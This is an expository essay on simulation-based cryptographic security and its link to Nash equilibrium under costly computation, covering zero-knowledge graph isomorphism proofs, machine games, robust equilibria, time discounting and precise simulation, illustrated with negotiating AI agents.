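# Simulation-based security against computationally bounded AI attackers: what the link to Nash equilibrium guarantees

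## What does it mean to prove a protocol secure by simulation?

A cryptographic protocol is a set of instructions for exchanging messages, written for parties who do not trust one another. For instance, bidders in an auction may want to find the highest bid without revealing the losing ones. If they all trusted the same outsider, each could hand over its bid in private and the outsider would announce the result. Such an outsider is often hard to find, so the protocol has to do the same job through messages alone. Cryptographers call the protocol secure if an attacker who takes part in it achieves only what the attacker could also have achieved had the parties used the outsider instead. They prove this by constructing a program, called the simulator, that deals only with the outsider and still reproduces everything the attacker saw and caused.

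Game theorists use a different test of whether a protocol can replace a trusted outsider. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can raise its expected payoff by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Dodis and Rabin, in *Cryptography and Game Theory*, call such strategies self-enforcing because a player who knows what everyone else will do still has no reason to deviate.

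Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, proved that a version of the simulation definition of security is equivalent to a statement about Nash equilibrium when players' payoffs take into account the computation they use. Players who weigh gains against computation resemble AI agents that bid or negotiate for their owners on a fixed compute budget. Could a simulation proof therefore certify a protocol against AI attackers with limited compute?

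### Comparing a real run with an ideal one

A secure protocol should teach the attacker nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, uses encryption as an example. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message may already know that it is in English, and can therefore state a true fact about it without having broken the encryption. So cryptographers compare two attackers with the same prior knowledge, one who also gets the encrypted message and one who gets only the message's length. If the second can work out as much as the first, the encrypted text did not help the first attacker.

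To prove that a scheme passes this test, we build the second attacker from the first. The second attacker picks its own key, encrypts a string of zeros of the right length, runs the first attacker on the result and copies its answer. If the first attacker's answers on the encrypted zeros differed noticeably from its answers on the real encrypted message, we could use it to tell the two encryptions apart efficiently, which a sound scheme doesn't allow.

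A simulation proof compares a real execution of a protocol with an ideal one. In the *real execution*, the parties run the actual protocol, and an attacker controls some of them. In the *ideal execution*, they communicate only with a *mediator*, an incorruptible trusted party that takes each player's input and returns the prescribed output (cryptographers call it an ideal functionality). A machine's *view* consists of its input, its random bits and the messages it receives during a run. The *simulator* is an attacker in the ideal execution that must reproduce the real attacker's view and the effects of its attack. A *distinguisher* is a test meant to tell real executions from ideal ones.

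The method goes back to *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), the full version of a 1985 conference paper. In it, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff studied how one machine, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a mathematical statement is true, and asked how much else the verifier learns. They had larger protocols in mind. Suppose a protocol would be secure if, at some point, an angel told one party whether the other was telling the truth. A proof that conveys only this fact should be able to replace the angel. They called such proofs zero-knowledge and gave the first interesting examples, from number theory.

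*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, published in full in 1991) showed that if secure encryption exists, every statement with a short, quickly checkable proof also has a zero-knowledge proof. This gave protocol designers a general method, which is to write a protocol for parties who follow instructions and then make each party prove, in zero knowledge, that every message it sends is the one the instructions prescribe.

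### A proof that gives away only its conclusion

An example from Goldreich and colleagues shows the whole method in miniature, without encryption or unproved assumptions. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the vertices of one (a permutation) turns it into the other. A proposed renaming is quick to check, and finding one is easy for many graphs, but nobody knows a method that is fast for all of them. *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, 2026) gives the best general bound on running time so far, which for graphs with $n$ vertices still grows faster than any fixed power of $n$.

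The prover and the verifier both know two graphs, $G_0$ and $G_1$. The prover also knows a secret permutation $\varphi$ that turns $G_0$ into $G_1$, and has to convince the verifier that the graphs are isomorphic without revealing $\varphi$. They repeat the following round $m$ times, where $m$ is the number of edges in each graph, making fresh random choices each time.

1. The prover picks a random permutation $\pi$, applies it to $G_1$ and sends the resulting graph $H$.
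2. The verifier flips a coin and sends the outcome, a challenge bit $\alpha$ that is 0 or 1. This is a request for a permutation that turns $G_\alpha$ into $H$.
3. If $\alpha = 1$, the prover sends $\pi$. If $\alpha = 0$, it sends the combination $\pi \circ \varphi$, which first turns $G_0$ into $G_1$ and then $G_1$ into $H$.
4. The verifier applies the permutation it received to $G_\alpha$ and checks that the result is $H$. If it is not, the verifier rejects and stops.

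A prover with a false claim will almost certainly fail. If $G_0$ and $G_1$ are not isomorphic, then $H$ can be isomorphic to at most one of them, and the prover cannot predict which isomorphism the coin flip will require it to show. It therefore fails each round with probability at least $1/2$ and passes all $m$ rounds with probability at most $2^{-m}$, which is less than one in a million for twenty rounds.

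In each round, the verifier receives either $\pi$ or $\pi \circ \varphi$, never both. The two together would reveal $\varphi$, but each alone is a random permutation. A verifier who follows the rules therefore learns nothing about $\varphi$, because it ends up with only a shuffled copy of a graph it already had and the permutation used to shuffle it, both of which it could have produced itself.

A cheating verifier is harder to reason about. Instead of flipping the coin, it might compute its challenge from $H$ to try to learn something from the combined answers. "We cannot really trust our intuition in such matters," Goldreich and colleagues write, and they give a proof that covers every efficient verifier, however it deviates from the protocol.

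The proof consists of a simulator. It has the verifier's program and the two graphs, but neither $\varphi$ nor a prover to talk to. It begins by fixing the verifier's random bits. Then, for each round, it does this:

1. It guesses the challenge in advance by picking a random bit $\beta$. It also picks a random permutation $\psi$, applies it to $G_\beta$ and calls the result $H$.
2. It runs the verifier's program on $H$ and reads off the challenge $\alpha$.
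3. If $\alpha = \beta$, the guess was right and $\psi$ is exactly the answer that the verifier asked for. The simulator writes down $H$, $\alpha$ and $\psi$ and goes on to the next round.
4. If $\alpha \neq \beta$, the simulator throws the attempt away, resets the verifier's program to where it stood at the start of the round and tries again with a new $\beta$ and a new $\psi$.

Because the two graphs are isomorphic, a randomly shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a randomly shuffled copy of the other. So $H$ contains no information about $\beta$, and no verifier, however clever, can make its challenge depend on the simulator's guess. The guess is right with probability 1/2. One attempt is enough half the time, two are enough in a further quarter of cases, and so on, which gives an average of

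$$1\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + 3\cdot\tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 2$$

attempts per round. The simulator thus does somewhat more work than the verifier it imitates, a difference that becomes important once computing has a price.

The simulator's record has exactly the same distribution as a genuine one, so no distinguisher can do better than random guessing. Once the verifier's random bits and all earlier rounds are fixed, its challenge depends only on $H$. In a genuine round, each possible $\pi$ then leads to a different triple of graph, challenge and answer, and all these triples are equally likely. In a simulated round, each of the same triples arises from exactly one choice of $\beta$ and $\psi$, and all of those choices are equally likely too. Discarding failed attempts slows the simulator down but does not make any triple more likely than another.

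The ability to fake the transcript shows that the verifier learned nothing from the real conversation. Suppose that some program could compute $\varphi$, or even a small hint about $\varphi$, from a real transcript. It would succeed just as often on a simulated transcript, because the two kinds have the same distribution. But the simulator never had $\varphi$, so the verifier could have found whatever the program found without the conversation, with about the same effort, knowing only that the graphs are isomorphic.

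The verifier has good reason to be convinced by the conversation, even though anyone can fake one, because it watched the messages arrive in order. A live prover has to send $H$ before it receives the challenge and cannot take $H$ back, whereas the simulator can discard its bad guesses. A third person who sees only the written record has no such reason to be convinced. The simulator's method also depends on the rounds coming one after another. With $k$ rounds at once, it would have to guess $k$ bits together, which would take $2^k$ attempts on average, as Block (2026), in *CS 594*, calculates for a protocol of the same form.

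### The general definition and its three strengths

In the graph example the verifier has no secret of its own, and the mediator would have only one thing to tell it, namely that the graphs are isomorphic. Most protocols have private inputs on every side. The definition that Dodis and Rabin give for the general case goes as follows. Let $\Pi$ be the protocol, $f$ the function that the mediator computes and $t$ the list of everyone's inputs. Write $\mathrm{REAL}_{A,\Pi}(t)$ for the output of an attacker $A$ after an actual run, together with the outputs of the honest parties, and $\mathrm{IDEAL}_{S,f}(t)$ for the output of a simulator $S$ together with the honest parties' outputs in the ideal execution. The protocol is secure if for every attacker $A$ there is a simulator $S$, in control of the same parties, such that for all inputs $t$

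$$\mathrm{REAL}_{A,\Pi}(t) \approx \mathrm{IDEAL}_{S,f}(t).$$

The comparison covers privacy because the attacker's output may include its entire view. The honest parties' outputs are also compared, to cover correctness. In the ideal execution, the mediator computes these outputs, so they are always correct. If a cheater could make an honest party output a wrong result in the real execution, a distinguisher would detect the difference.

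An attacker can always lie about its own input, and the mediator could not prevent that either. The simulator therefore has to infer from the attacker's behaviour which input the attacker is in effect using, and pass it to the mediator. Lindell describes this as one of three tasks a simulator may face. The other two are producing a convincing view and making that view consistent with the output the mediator sends back.

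The symbol $\approx$ means "indistinguishable", which can have three meanings. Goldwasser and colleagues explain them with a judge (the distinguisher) who receives a sample and has to decide which of two sources it came from.

With *perfect* security the two sources are identical, so no judge does better than chance, whatever its computing power. The graph isomorphism proof has perfect security.

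With *statistical* security, the sources may differ, but by so little that computing power doesn't help a judge tell them apart. In one example, the first source produces all strings of $n$ bits with equal probability. The second does the same, except that it never produces the string of all zeros and produces the string of all ones twice as often. For $n = 100$, a judge could draw samples for a lifetime without seeing either string.

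With *computational* security, the sources may differ greatly, as long as no feasible computation can detect the difference. For example, under a good encryption scheme, no ciphertext encrypts both 0 and 1. A judge with unlimited time could therefore sort encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 perfectly, but a judge with realistic resources does hardly better than guessing.

A distinguisher's advantage, which measures its success, is the difference between the probability that it outputs 1 on a real execution and the probability that it outputs 1 on an ideal one. The *error*, $\varepsilon$, is the largest advantage that any permitted distinguisher can have, on a scale from 0 to 1. Perfect security requires an error of 0. The other two levels require a negligible error, which means that as the security parameter $\lambda$ (roughly the length of the keys) increases, the error eventually falls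 below $1/\lambda$, below $1/\lambda^2$ and below every higher power of $1/\lambda$. "Feasible" means that running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $\lambda$. Such a definition does not by itself give the error for any particular key length.

Computational security also depends on a hardness assumption, the unproved premise that no feasible algorithm solves a certain problem, such as factoring large integers. Proving this premise for factoring would settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. That question was still open in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

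Two negotiating agents generally cannot avoid the hardness assumption by aiming for perfect or statistical security. The general-purpose protocols in Dodis and Rabin's survey that are secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power require most of the parties to be honest, or rely on physical aids such as sealed envelopes and ballot boxes. When there are only two parties and either may cheat, there is no honest majority. For that case, the survey describes a protocol that rests on a hardness assumption and guarantees correctness and privacy, but not that both sides receive their output. A cheater may learn its own result and then stop before the other side gets one, and the ideal execution has to allow for this as well.

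### Two agents and a price

Suppose a buyer and a seller each send an AI agent to negotiate over an item. The buyer will pay at most $v$, the seller will accept no less than $c$, and each wants to keep their limit secret from the other. A mediator could use a midpoint rule. If $v$ is at least $c$, the agents trade at the price $p = (v+c)/2$, and otherwise the mediator announces no trade. With $v = 100$ and $c = 60$, the price is 80.

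Without the mediator, the simplest protocol is for the seller's agent to announce $c$, the buyer's agent to reply with $v$, and both to calculate the price. This fails the definition in two ways. First, it reveals too much to the buyer's agent. If $c$ is 130, there is no trade, and the mediator would have told the buyer's agent only that $c$ is above 100. In the real execution, the agent's view contains the number 130. A simulator has no way to obtain that number, so a distinguisher that is given the inputs will be able to tell the simulated view from the real one.

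The other failure occurs when an agent cheats. The buyer's agent hears 60, replies "60" and gets the item for 60, and it can do the same for any $c$ up to its limit. In the ideal execution, the agent must give the mediator a number before it hears anything, so no simulator could match the seller's limit every time. The general protocols that Dodis and Rabin describe prevent both failures. The agents first commit to their inputs, then compute on the hidden values and reveal only the result.

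Even so, after every honest trade under the midpoint rule, each agent can work out the other's limit. The buyer's agent knows that the price $p$ is 80 and its own limit $v$ is 100, so the seller's limit must be $2p - v = 60$. The seller's agent can do the same calculation with its own limit and get 100.

The protocol is still secure, because an agent that had dealt only with the mediator would also have received the price and could have done the same subtraction. The simulator also gets the price from the mediator, so it can compute 60 and build a view to match. The definition rules out leaks through the messages but permits any leak that the mediator's output causes, so a secure protocol can still reveal the limits that the buyer and the seller wanted to keep private.

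Leaking less requires a different mediator. Dodis and Rabin illustrate this with an auction in which one mediator tells every bidder who won and at what price, while another tells only the auctioneer and the winner. In the trading example, the mediator could use a price fixed in advance and report only whether both sides accept it. Each agent would then learn at most one yes-or-no fact about the other's limit. But a fixed price would prevent some good trades. At a price of 110, for example, a buyer with a limit of 100 and a seller with a limit of 60 would not trade.

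The definition also permits the buyer's agent to submit 70 when its true limit is 100, which would lower the price from 80 to 65. The agent could tell the mediator the same lie, so the simulator passes the 70 along. Whether the agent gains by lying is a question about incentives, which the definition does not address.

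## How does a price on computation change a game?

An agent considering an attack on a protocol has to weigh its possible winnings against the cost of the attempt. Game theorists traditionally count only the winnings, as if computation were free. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, illustrate why the cost of computation matters with a one-player game. The player is given a random odd $n$-bit number and asked whether it is prime. A right answer earns 2 dollars and a wrong one costs 1,000 dollars. The player can also decline to answer and take 1 dollar.

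If computing is free, the player should always work out the answer, however long the number is. If a test costs $c(n)$ dollars, a player who tests ends up with $2 - c(n)$, which beats declining only while $c(n)$ is below 1. Suppose, to put figures on it, that a test costs 1 cent at 500 bits and that the cost grows with the cube of the length. The player could also skip the test and always answer "composite". About $2/(n \ln 2)$ of all odd $n$-bit numbers are prime, so this blind guess earns $2 - 1002 \cdot 2/(n \ln 2)$ on average. At these made-up prices, the average earnings in dollars are:

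| Length in bits | Test | Decline | Always answer "composite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.99 | 1.00 | −3.78 |
| 1,000 | 1.92 | 1.00 | −0.89 |
| 2,000 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 2,500 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 3,000 | −0.16 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

Testing is the best choice up to about 2,300 bits, and declining is best from there to about 2,900. Beyond that, primes are so rare that guessing blindly is best, though a heavier penalty would raise that second threshold.

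### The machine game

To study such choices in general, Halpern and Pass let each player choose a program instead of a move. They call the result a *machine game*. With $m$ players, it goes like this:

1. Each player $i$ chooses a program $M_i$ (formally a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer).
2. Chance gives each player a type $t_i$, which is its private information, such as the buyer's limit. All players know the probabilities of the types in advance.
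3. Each program runs and outputs an action $a_i$. Its view $v_i$ now contains only what it actually reads, since reading may cost something too.
4. A *complexity function* $\mathscr{C}_i$ assigns a cost $c_i = \mathscr{C}_i(M_i, v_i)$, a whole number, to the program on that view.
5. Player $i$ receives the utility $u_i(\vec t, \vec a, \vec c)$, which may depend on everyone's types, actions and costs.

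The cost can stand for running time, memory, program length or a mixture of these. Utility is often winnings minus cost, but it doesn't have to be. Because the utility formula includes everyone's costs, it can also describe an agent that wants to finish before its rival.

Write $U_i(\vec M)$ for player $i$'s expected utility when the players use the programs $\vec M = (M_1, \dots, M_m)$, and $\vec M_{-i}$ for the programs of everyone except $i$. The list $\vec M$ is an *ε-Nash equilibrium* if, for every player $i$ and every alternative program $M_i'$,

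$$U_i(M_i, \vec M_{-i}) \ \ge\ U_i(M_i', \vec M_{-i}) - \varepsilon.$$

No player can then gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching programs alone. With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

In a machine game, it matters that the average in $U_i$ runs over all types. For any one prime number, the winning program that needs the least computation just prints "prime". But the player must choose a program before seeing the number, and a program that has to handle every number must either test whether the number is prime or decline.

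In Halpern and Pass's model, running a program lowers a player's utility, but finding the program does not. They assume that players already know what every program does and how complex it is to run, which fits players with long experience of the game. The model would greatly understate the effort of an AI agent that spends most of its budget looking for an attack and little on carrying it out, unless the complexity function included the search, which it can. If a protocol's designers publish the honest program, so that players don't have to search for it, and writing any other program lowers a player's utility by more than $\varepsilon$, then an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium becomes an exact one, because the gain from deviating is smaller than the loss from writing the program. Accounting for the whole search is harder, since a player that is still looking for programs may not know the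 probabilities and utilities it needs to choose among them.

### Three ways to limit a player

Cryptographers usually limit computation instead of putting a price on it. *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, by Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, allows players any program that runs in polynomial time. One of its examples is the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or to yield. If both yield they get 4 each, if both dare they get nothing, and if only one dares it gets 5 and the other gets 1. A mediator can choose at random among the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, and tell each player only its own move. Neither player then gains by disobeying, and each earns $3\tfrac{1}{3}$ on average, whereas the best fair mixture of the game's Nash equilibria gives 3.

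Dodis and colleagues replace this mediator with a cryptographic protocol and prove that following it is a *computational Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no player can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another polynomial-time program. They have to allow a negligible gain because a player might guess the secret key.

A player limited to polynomial time still computes for free within that limit, so it has no reason not to try guessing a key. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues, 2025) shows that trying to break the cryptography can remain a best response for such a player. One guess at a 128-bit key that unlocks a billion dollars is worth about $3 \times 10^{-30}$ dollars, so a player should guess if computing is free but not if it has to pay for electricity.

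Psomas and colleagues prefer a different remedy, *pseudo-Nash equilibrium*, in which a player compares average payoffs over a polynomial number of sample runs instead of expected payoffs. A lucky guess almost never appears in the samples, so it has no influence, however large the prize. They prove that a Nash equilibrium of a game with unbreakable cryptography becomes a pseudo-Nash equilibrium when real cryptography replaces it, as long as the cryptography depends on assumptions such as hardness and not on how the players behave. They consider earlier definitions, including those that put a cost on computing steps, too cumbersome for most economists. That complaint is fair, but their definition leaves out the price of computing, which determines whether a feasible attack is worth running.

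Economists had put a price on complexity long before. In Rubinstein's (1986) *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, players choose finite automata, which are machines that move between a fixed number of internal states. Each player pays a tiny fee for every state in its machine, whether or not the machine ever enters that state. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The strategy tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, needs one state for cooperating and one for defecting. Two tit-for-tat machines cooperate forever and never enter the defecting state. Each player can therefore save a fee by deleting that state, but this also removes the threat that deterred the other player from defecting. Rubinstein concludes that steady cooperation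 cannot be a solution of the infinitely repeated game.

Small changes to the charge can reverse such results. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, found that the same kind of charge strongly restricts equilibria. But Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, proved that if players are charged for memory and may choose their automata at random, equilibria can again produce every feasible payoff that gives each player at least what it could secure alone.

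Halpern and Pass charge for each run of a program, so the charge can vary with the input. Rubinstein's fee is the special case where the complexity function counts states. But when Halpern and Pass charge for memory in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, $N$, tit for tat becomes an equilibrium. The program receives the opponent's last move as an input, so tit for tat needs no memory. Without the charge, the best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 points in that round but requires the player to count rounds. If a point in round $k$ is worth $\delta^k$ points at the start, with $\delta$ between 0.5 and 1, then tit for tat is an equilibrium whenever $N$ is above 2 and the charge for memory is at least $2\delta^N$. For $\delta = 0.9$ and 50 rounds, a charge of about 0.01 points is enough.

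### What breaks, and when equilibria exist

Every ordinary game with finitely many players and moves has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, but a machine game can lack one. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, and each player then loses 1 point if its program always makes the same move, or 2 points if its program uses random bits. If the first player's program randomises, its average winnings against the second player are a weighted average of what rock, paper and scissors would each win. At least one of the three moves wins at least as much as that average, and a program that always plays it loses 1 point less for computation, so the first player would do better by switching. The same holds for the second player, so neither program can randomise in an equilibrium. But if both moves are fixed, at least one player can do better by changing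 its move, so no equilibrium exists.

The game can lack an equilibrium even without a direct charge for random bits. Halpern and Pass also consider a version in which the first 10,000 steps are free. A program that tosses at most $T$ fair coins can only produce probabilities that are multiples of $1/2^T$. Since $1/3$ is not such a multiple, no program with a fixed time limit can play the three moves with exactly equal probability, and again no equilibrium exists. But a program can come extremely close by tossing two coins, assigning three of the four outcomes to the three moves, and trying again on the fourth until its free steps run out. Two such programs form an ε-Nash equilibrium with a tiny $\varepsilon$, so the example does not undermine a definition that tolerates small errors, as most definitions of security do.

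In other games, charging for randomness does no harm. Halpern and Pass describe a tennis server who picks left or right in each of $\ell$ rounds and loses many points for using more than a few truly random bits. The server can stretch those few bits with a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random to anyone with limited computing power. Suppose the receiver gains 1 point for a right guess and loses 1 for a wrong one. If no program the receiver can feasibly run predicts the next serve with probability above $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$, then guessing earns at most $2\varepsilon\ell$ points on average over the match. When a prediction program costs more than that, the receiver should not try to predict, and the server has no reason to randomise better. The generator therefore has to be secure only against programs that would be worth their cost to the opponent.

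The *revelation principle*, a standard tool for designing auctions and other mechanisms, also fails. Under this principle, if players can reach an equilibrium with some mediator, there is another mediator for which it is an equilibrium for all players to report their whole type truthfully and then follow the mediator's advice. Halpern and Pass give a counterexample with two players who each hold an $n$-bit string. The strings are either identical or agree in at most $k$ places, where $k$ is much smaller than $n$. A player earns 1 point for correctly saying which, but only if it has sent fewer than $k+2$ bits.

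With $n = 1000$ and $k = 10$, each player can send its first 11 bits to a mediator, who reports whether they match. Different strings agree in at most 10 places, so if the first 11 bits match, the strings are identical. A player that sent all 1,000 bits would forfeit the point, whatever the mediator did with them. A designer who penalizes communication or computing therefore cannot simply assume that honest players send the mediator everything they know.

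Halpern and Pass prove that equilibria exist under two sets of conditions. Both require finitely many types, and probabilities and payoffs that a computer can calculate to any accuracy. In the first case, computing does not reduce a player's payoff and the programs' outputs have bounded length. In the second, computing may reduce the payoff but randomising does not. Players in this second case choose among finitely many deterministic programs, possibly at random, and any deduction for computing depends only on the program they run.

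The framework also has the opposite problem, since any strategies that programs can carry out become an equilibrium if every alternative is expensive enough that no player wants to change. Halpern and Pass reply that people do stick with strategies they know to be imperfect because switching is a bother. That is a reasonable claim about people, but it doesn't help someone relying on a protocol if the high prices exist only in the model.

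### When the computer gets faster

Even a realistic price list goes out of date as computers improve. Halpern and Pass deal with this in their 2008 paper by asking which equilibria survive a limited fall in costs. Let $p$ be a function from costs to costs. A complexity function $\mathscr{C}'$ is *at most a p-speedup* of $\mathscr{C}$ if, for every program $M$ and view $v$,

$$\mathscr{C}'(M,v) \ \le\ \mathscr{C}(M,v) \ \le\ p\big(\mathscr{C}'(M,v)\big).$$

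The first inequality means that no cost rises, and the second limits how far costs can fall. With $p(n) = 2n$, they can fall by at most half. A *p-robust ε-equilibrium* is a list of programs that remains an ε-Nash equilibrium in every game that differs from the original only by such a speedup for each player.

Suppose the buyer's agent gains 20 dollars from an honest trade, and its honest program costs 10 dollars to run. The only tempting alternative is an attack that costs 50 dollars to run and brings in $G$ dollars. The agent nets 10 dollars from honesty and $G - 50$ from the attack, so honesty is a best response as long as $G$ is at most 60. On a computer twice as fast, the costs fall to 5 and 25 dollars. The agent now nets 15 dollars from honesty and $G - 25$ from the attack, which lowers the threshold to 40. An attack that brings in 50 dollars therefore becomes more profitable than honesty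 when the agent moves to the faster computer.

Robustness for $p(n) = 2n$ requires still more, because the definition allows a different speedup for every program and view. A better algorithm might halve the cost of the attack and leave the honest program at 10 dollars. The attack is then unprofitable only if $G - 25 \le 10$, or $G \le 35$.

Halpern and Pass compare robustness to refinements such as sequential equilibrium, which also discard unconvincing Nash equilibria. Robustness becomes essential in their equivalence theorem, where a protocol counts as a universal implementation of a mediator only if it preserves robust equilibria across a class of games. Robustness does not remove the need to know the price of an attack, and a guarantee for twofold speedups does not cover tenfold ones.

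### Discounting by computing time

*Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) accounts for faster computers in the payoffs in another way. It multiplies a player's payoff by $(1-\delta)^t$ if the player's program runs for $t$ steps, much as economists discount money that arrives later. The discount rate $\delta$ depends on both the player's impatience and the computer's speed. If two players' payoffs halve with each second of waiting, and their computers perform a million and a trillion steps per second, their discount rates are roughly $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-12}$.

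They apply discounting to a game in which Alice sends Bob a whole number and Bob tries to factor it. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1, before discounting. Without discounting, Bob always wins. With it, Alice can send a random number that is quick to write down but slow to factor. For example, if her discount rate is $10^{-6}$ per step and each bit takes one step, she can send a 50,000-bit number and keep about 95 percent of her payoff. Bob can give up immediately and get 1, or factor the number in $t$ steps and get $2(1-10^{-12})^t$, where $10^{-12}$ is his discount rate. Factoring gives him more than giving up only if it takes fewer than about $7 \times 10^{11}$ steps.

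To connect this with the theory of hard problems, Fortnow and Santhanam let both discount rates shrink towards zero, with Bob's equal to a fixed power of Alice's. A pair of programs is a *uniform equilibrium* if, in this limit, neither player gains by switching to another fixed program. They prove that if Alice can quickly generate numbers that no polynomial-time program factors with more than a vanishing chance of success, then a uniform equilibrium exists in which Alice wins. Any program that earned Bob noticeably more than giving up would factor a noticeable share of her numbers in polynomial time, which contradicts the assumption. Conversely, if some polynomial-time program factors nearly all the numbers Alice can quickly generate, and Bob's computer is sufficiently faster than Alice's, then Bob wins in every uniform equilibrium.

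The hardness assumption directly affects strategy here, but it doesn't determine who wins. Even if factoring is hard, there is another uniform equilibrium in which Alice sends the number 2 and Bob factors it. Fortnow and Santhanam argue that Alice, who moves first, would naturally choose the equilibrium in which she wins.

Discounting also gives equilibria to some games that otherwise have none. In the game where the player who names the larger whole number wins the pot, there is no ordinary equilibrium, since a player can always name a larger number. With discounting, a uniform equilibrium exists, in which both players spend so long writing down enormous numbers that their payoffs shrink to nothing. Fortnow and Santhanam prove that, with discounting, a uniform equilibrium exists for every two-player game with bounded, computable payoffs, even if there are infinitely many possible moves,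 provided that the moves can be listed. But discounting can only shrink a positive payoff towards zero, so unlike a charge for computation, it cannot make an attacker lose more from a failed attack than they hoped to win.

It also penalizes time but not hardware. If Bob may choose a different program for each discount rate, he can use one with a built-in table of the factors of every number Alice might send. Looking up the answer is fast, so he wins in every equilibrium that withstands such programs, however hard factoring is, as long as his discount rate shrinks faster than Alice's. The table would be exponentially large and impossible to build, so Fortnow and Santhanam suggest limiting program size as well. Halpern and Pass's complexity function can penalize size directly. A trained AI model is a milder version of Bob's table, because much of the computing that makes it useful to an attacker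 happened before the attack and is not counted in its running time.

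## How closely must the simulator imitate the attacker?

If the attacker could not afford to run the simulation, the simulation does not show that the attack gains nothing. Suppose a program attacks a protocol and wins 5 dollars each time. It takes 1,000 steps in 99 percent of runs and 1,000,000 in the rest, an average of 10,990. Ordinary definitions of security limit only the simulator's worst-case running time, so a valid simulator may take 1,000,000 steps every time. At 1 dollar per 100,000 steps, the attack costs 11 cents on average and earns a profit of 4.89 dollars, while the simulation wins the same 5 dollars but costs 10, for a loss of 5 dollars.

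If honest play earns 1 dollar, a player who deals with the mediator has no reason to run the simulator, and honesty can be an equilibrium. Once the protocol replaces the mediator, the player does better by attacking. So the equilibrium does not carry over, even though the protocol meets the ordinary definition of security.

### Matching costs run by run

Pass (2006), in *A Precise Computational Approach to Knowledge*, closes this gap with *precise simulation*, developed jointly with Silvio Micali. The simulator's cost in each run must stay close to the attacker's cost in the view that the simulator outputs. If $S$ is the simulator, $A$ the attacker, $v$ that view and $n$ the length of the input, then in every run

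$$\mathrm{steps}(S) \ \le\ p\big(n, \mathrm{steps}(A, v)\big).$$

The function $p$ is the *precision*. With $p(n,t) = 2t$, a simulator that outputs a view in which the attacker took 1,000 steps may take at most 2,000 steps. The table compares this requirement with two looser ones. In the last column, a program can get the 5 dollars only if it finishes within 10,000 steps.

| Program | Steps (fast view) | Steps (slow view) | Average cost ($) | Average profit ($) | Profit with deadline ($) |
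|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 4.89 | 4.84 |
| Simulator matching the worst case | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10.00 | −5.00 | −10.00 |
| Simulator matching the average | 10,990 | 10,990 | 0.11 | 4.89 | −0.11 |
| Simulator with precision $2t$ | 2,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.22 | 4.78 | 4.73 |

Matching the attacker's average number of steps is enough when each step lowers utility by the same amount. It isn't enough when there is a deadline, because a simulator that always takes 10,990 steps will miss any shorter deadline every time. Machine games let utility depend on the number of steps in any way, so they require the run-by-run bound.

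The problem also arises with well-known simulators. Pass describes one, by Feige and Shamir, that runs the attacker's program $n^2$ times with new messages. If each run has a 1 percent chance of being slow, all of them are fast with probability $0.99^{n^2}$, which is about one in 8,500 for $n = 30$. The simulator's total running time therefore almost always includes at least one slow run.

A precise simulator also reproduces the spread of the attacker's running times. If the attacker finishes within $t$ steps with a certain probability, the simulator finishes within $p(n,t)$ steps with at least that probability, minus a negligible amount. Otherwise a distinguisher could tell the simulation from a real execution by rerunning the attacker on the view it received and counting the steps.

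Precision matters most for secrets that take a large but feasible amount of computation to find. Pass gives the example of a researcher who finds a correlation in a public database after $n^5$ steps of work and wants to prove it without helping anyone find other correlations. The ordinary definition protects only what no polynomial-time program can compute, so the proof might give away a second correlation that would also have taken $n^5$ steps to find. For $n = 1{,}000$ that is $10^{15}$ steps, or 10 billion dollars at the price above. A precise proof would reduce its recipient's work by at most a small factor, even if P equalled NP.

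### A simulator that watches the clock

The retrying simulator for graph isomorphism is not precise. It may take 1,000,000 steps on an attempt it discards and then keep one in which the attacker took 1,000. It treats the attacker's program as a *black box*, feeding in messages and reading the replies without measuring how long each reply takes.

Pass proves that no black-box simulator can achieve even polynomial precision, except for statements that a computer could decide without the prover in about the time the simulator is allowed. For any harder statement, the simulator must sometimes send the attacker a message that does not appear in the final view. Otherwise, a cheating prover could run the simulator live and convince the verifier of false statements. The proof then uses an attacker that pauses for a very long time with probability $1/m$ in each of $m$ rounds and decides when to pause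 by scrambling the messages it has received. With $m = 10$, the probability that a discarded message triggers a pause while the final view contains none is $0.1 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about 3.5 percent, and the simulator then runs far longer than polynomial precision allows for that view.

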